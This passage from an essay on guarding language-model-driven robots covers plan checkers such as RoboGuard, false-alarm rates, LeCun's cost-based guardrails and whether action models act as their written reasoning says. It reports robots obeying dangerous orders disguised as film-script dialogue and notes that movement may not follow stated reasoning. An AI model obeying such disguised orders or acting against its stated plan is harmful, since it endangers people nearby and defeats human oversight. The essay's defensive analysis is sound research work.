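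In the microwave example, the planner might propose picking up the metal bowl and putting it in the microwave. The checker would allow the first step, since nothing forbids holding a metal bowl, and block the second. The planner would receive the reason and could then choose the plastic bowl. Giving a reason has an advantage over simply stopping the arm, because a language model can usually use an explanation that would have no effect on an action model.

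A separate checker also matters when somebody tries to trick the robot. Barez describes tests in which AI-controlled robots refused orders like "hit that person" but obeyed dangerous orders presented as dialogue for a film script. A program that checks only the planned movements doesn't receive the script, so the trick can't work on it.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested such a defence in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. Their system, RoboGuard, starts with general rules. A language model that the attacker can't reach works out what those rules mean in the robot's current surroundings and writes the results in temporal logic. An algorithm then changes the robot's plan as little as possible to satisfy them. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out under attack from 92% to below 2.5%, with no loss of performance on safe plans.

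That is strong evidence that a plan can be easier to check than the request behind it. But RoboGuard still relies on a language model to apply the rules to a particular room, so it could misjudge the room as any other model could.

Rules can also block what the user wants. Some microwaves come with a metal rack that is safe to use, but a rule against putting any metal in the microwave would stop a robot from using it. Even a low rate of wrongly blocked plans matters, because most plans in a home are harmless. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and a checker catches 97.5% of the dangerous plans but wrongly blocks 2% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 plans, it would stop about 10 dangerous ones and 200 safe ones. A family that gets twenty false alarms for every real one may well turn the checker off. Tests of rule-bound robots therefore need to include many ordinary tasks as well as attacks.

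### Planning against written objectives

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes building explicit objectives into a machine's basic design. The machine uses a world model to predict the results of its possible actions. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, and the machine searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. Some costs measure progress on the task, and others are guardrails that designers would fix so that learning couldn't change them.

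Suppose the robot has to carry hot soup to the table and a child is sitting on the floor. The direct route takes 10 seconds and passes close to the child, while the detour takes 16. The robot chooses the route with the lower total penalty, and each second adds 1. If passing close to the child with hot soup adds 5, the direct route totals 15 and the robot takes it. If it adds 100, the robot takes the detour. A designer can read that number, see that 5 is too low and change it without retraining the world model. An ordinary vision-language-action model has no such number to read, because any caution around children is spread through its weights.

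LeCun argues that a machine built this way has to obey its guardrails because obeying them is part of how it picks each action. A language model has only learned a tendency to behave well, so an unusual request may lead it to misbehave. The failures in the tests with film scripts and reversed corrections fit this criticism.

But the designer can read only the guardrail's penalty of 100, not the condition that triggers it. LeCun's world models predict in a learned internal code, because predicting every pixel would waste computation on details like the pattern of steam. Somebody then has to train another network to recognise "hot soup near a child" in that code. If that network fails to recognise the child, the penalty isn't applied and the robot takes the direct route.

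*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that LeCun and his then colleagues at Meta trained on a large collection of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan how to pick up and place objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. The goal was a picture of the desired result, and the robot chose the actions whose predicted outcome came closest to that picture. Planning took about 16 seconds per action. The experiment tested the planning but hardly tested the guardrails, because a picture can't express a condition like "don't wake the baby".

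Another argument for explicit representations is that the meaning of a request depends on context. Which bowl the woman means by "the bowl" depends on what she was just looking at, what she said a minute ago and what she expects the robot to do next. A robot could show her its model of this shared situation, for instance by marking one bowl on a screen as "the bowl" and labelling it plastic. She could then correct a wrong label as easily as a wrong goal. If the robot recorded only goals, she wouldn't have that chance. But there are thousands of facts about a kitchen, so the robot would have to pick the few that matter to its plan, and it might leave out the one it had wrong.

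### The reply from builders of end-to-end models

People who build end-to-end models can reply that any written layer loses information. The instruction "Pick up the bowl" leaves out that the soup is close to the rim and the counter is wet, though the camera image may show both. A planner that passes only words to the arm has to predict which details matter, while a single network can learn this from examples. This argument applies the bitter lesson to movement. It has some support, since Alt and colleagues note that π0.5 can work in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms after training on a mixture of data from other robots, web images and labelled steps.

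They can also argue that the failures on LIBERO come from narrow training. Researchers had adapted those models to a few scenes in which the picture alone revealed the task, and the models learned to rely on the picture. Park and colleagues' gain from 53% to 84% suggests that richer descriptions help, and *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents Physical Intelligence's newer model as "steerable". This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the problem could return whenever someone adapts a good general model to one home with a small number of demonstrations. Google says its on-device model typically needs fewer than 200 examples to learn a new robot body. If nearly all of a family's examples showed the robot picking up the same blue bowl, it might keep doing that whatever they asked for.

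Another answer is that an action model can put its reasoning into words. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that does this before it moves, so a person could read "picking up the metal bowl" and object. This is useful, but the movement may not follow the words, just as a coding agent may not follow its restated plan. The experiments with corrections give reason for concern, because the models moved in much the same way whether the advice was right or reversed. An engineer could test for this by changing "metal" to "plastic" in the written reasoning and seeing whether the arm changes direction.
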